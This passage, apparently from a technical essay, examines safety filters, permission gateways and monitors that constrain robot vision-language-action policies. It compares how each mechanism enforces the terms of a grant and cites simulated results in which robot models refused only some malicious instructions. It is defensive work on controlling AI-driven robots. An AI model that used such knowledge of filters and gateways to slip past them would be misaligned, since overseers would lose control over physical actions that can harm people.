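Both groups also demonstrated their filters on real robots without measuring performance, so all the percentages come from simulation. Hu and colleagues tried two tasks on a Franka arm, each with two arrangements of obstacles, and show the results in a video without trial counts. Wilkinson and colleagues trained π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none with obstacles. On a cluttered table, the unfiltered arm hit several objects, while the filtered arm finished without touching any. In another run, the filtered arm moved the banana twice while a person and a ball kept getting in its way.

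A filter can also disrupt the policy. Hu and colleagues found that the arm sometimes avoided an obstacle but then failed to complete its task. They explain that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in training, such as unusually high ones, where the policy may behave erratically. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same problem and addresses it by training on more varied demonstrations, so that a correction is less likely to leave the robot in an unfamiliar position. A planner can respond to the reason given for a refusal, but a policy that outputs joint commands usually gets only the next camera images and may keep issuing commands that the filter has to correct. After a few seconds of constant corrections, the monitor should stop the policy and report to the planner which limit the policy reached.

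### Is geometry enough?

These experiments measure safety, and none tests what happens when two callers have different grants, when a permission is withdrawn during a grasp, or when the robot can safely reach a cup but may not take it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions work by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions to enforce semantic rules, which depend on what objects are, but those are also safety rules. The table is therefore a judgement based on how the methods work, not a test result.

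| Term of the grant | Permission to start | Output limits | Filter with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking, and for which task | Enforced | Lost | Lost |
| Ten-minute limit | Blocks late starts | Can reject late commands | Can bring the robot to a stop |
| Kitchen only | Checks where the robot starts | Enforced for a fixed arm | Enforced if the position estimate is right |
| Speed | Lost | Enforced | Enforced |
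| Grip force | Lost | Enforced with a torque cap | Needs a torque cap or force sensor as well |
| Distance from people | Lost | Lost | Enforced for people the sensors detect |
| The white cup, not the blue one | Named but not enforced | Lost | Enforced if trusted software marks the white cup |
| Whose cup it is | Checked if somebody supplies the answer | Lost | Lost |
| No pouring | Named but not enforced | Enforced with a limit on tilt | Enforced with a limit on tilt |

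There is a good case for relying on limits on geometry and force, because a filter can apply them to every policy, including one that does not follow its instruction. More of a grant can be expressed as geometry than one might expect. For example, the filter can treat a closed room as a wall, and it can implement "don't pour" by requiring the gripper to stay within, say, 20 degrees of upright while it holds a cup.

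A geometric filter can also limit which objects the arm touches. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter would normally treat the banana as an obstacle, so their software detects the objects named in the task and removes them from the obstacle map. In some simulations, the policy reached for the wrong object and the filter kept the arm from touching it. Although these runs counted as failures, a grant for one white cup should block contact with other objects in the same way.

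However, this works only because something decided beforehand that the arm could touch the banana. In their system, that decision comes from the task description. If any program could write the description, it could permit contact with the phone on the counter as easily as with the cup. So the gateway has to check what the request means before the policy starts, and then mark the permitted object for the filter. This early check matters most for ownership. Measurements of distance and force can't show which of two identical white cups belongs to a colleague, so somebody has to point to the right one.

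Another learned model would be a weak substitute for that check. Cui and colleagues gave two models built for robots a picture and an instruction, and asked whether the action was safe. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80 per cent of openly malicious instructions but only 20 per cent of the subtlest ones. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56 and 36 per cent respectively. The models were judging danger, which can sometimes be inferred from a picture, whereas permission often depends on facts the picture doesn't show.

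The excavator study by Heydari Shahna and colleagues comes closest to testing the two replies against each other, although it did not involve a vision-language-action model. A gateway that checked only the physics of each motion let 504 unauthorised motions start, the same number as a system with no checks. The full gateway let none start.

The full gateway's approvals wouldn't work for π0.7 because it can't supply a complete motion in advance. It plans only a second ahead and revises the plan two or three times a second. An approval for such a policy could instead cover its version, the exact instruction, the marked object and the filter's settings. Changing any of these would require a new approval, but the policy could still choose its own path to the cup.
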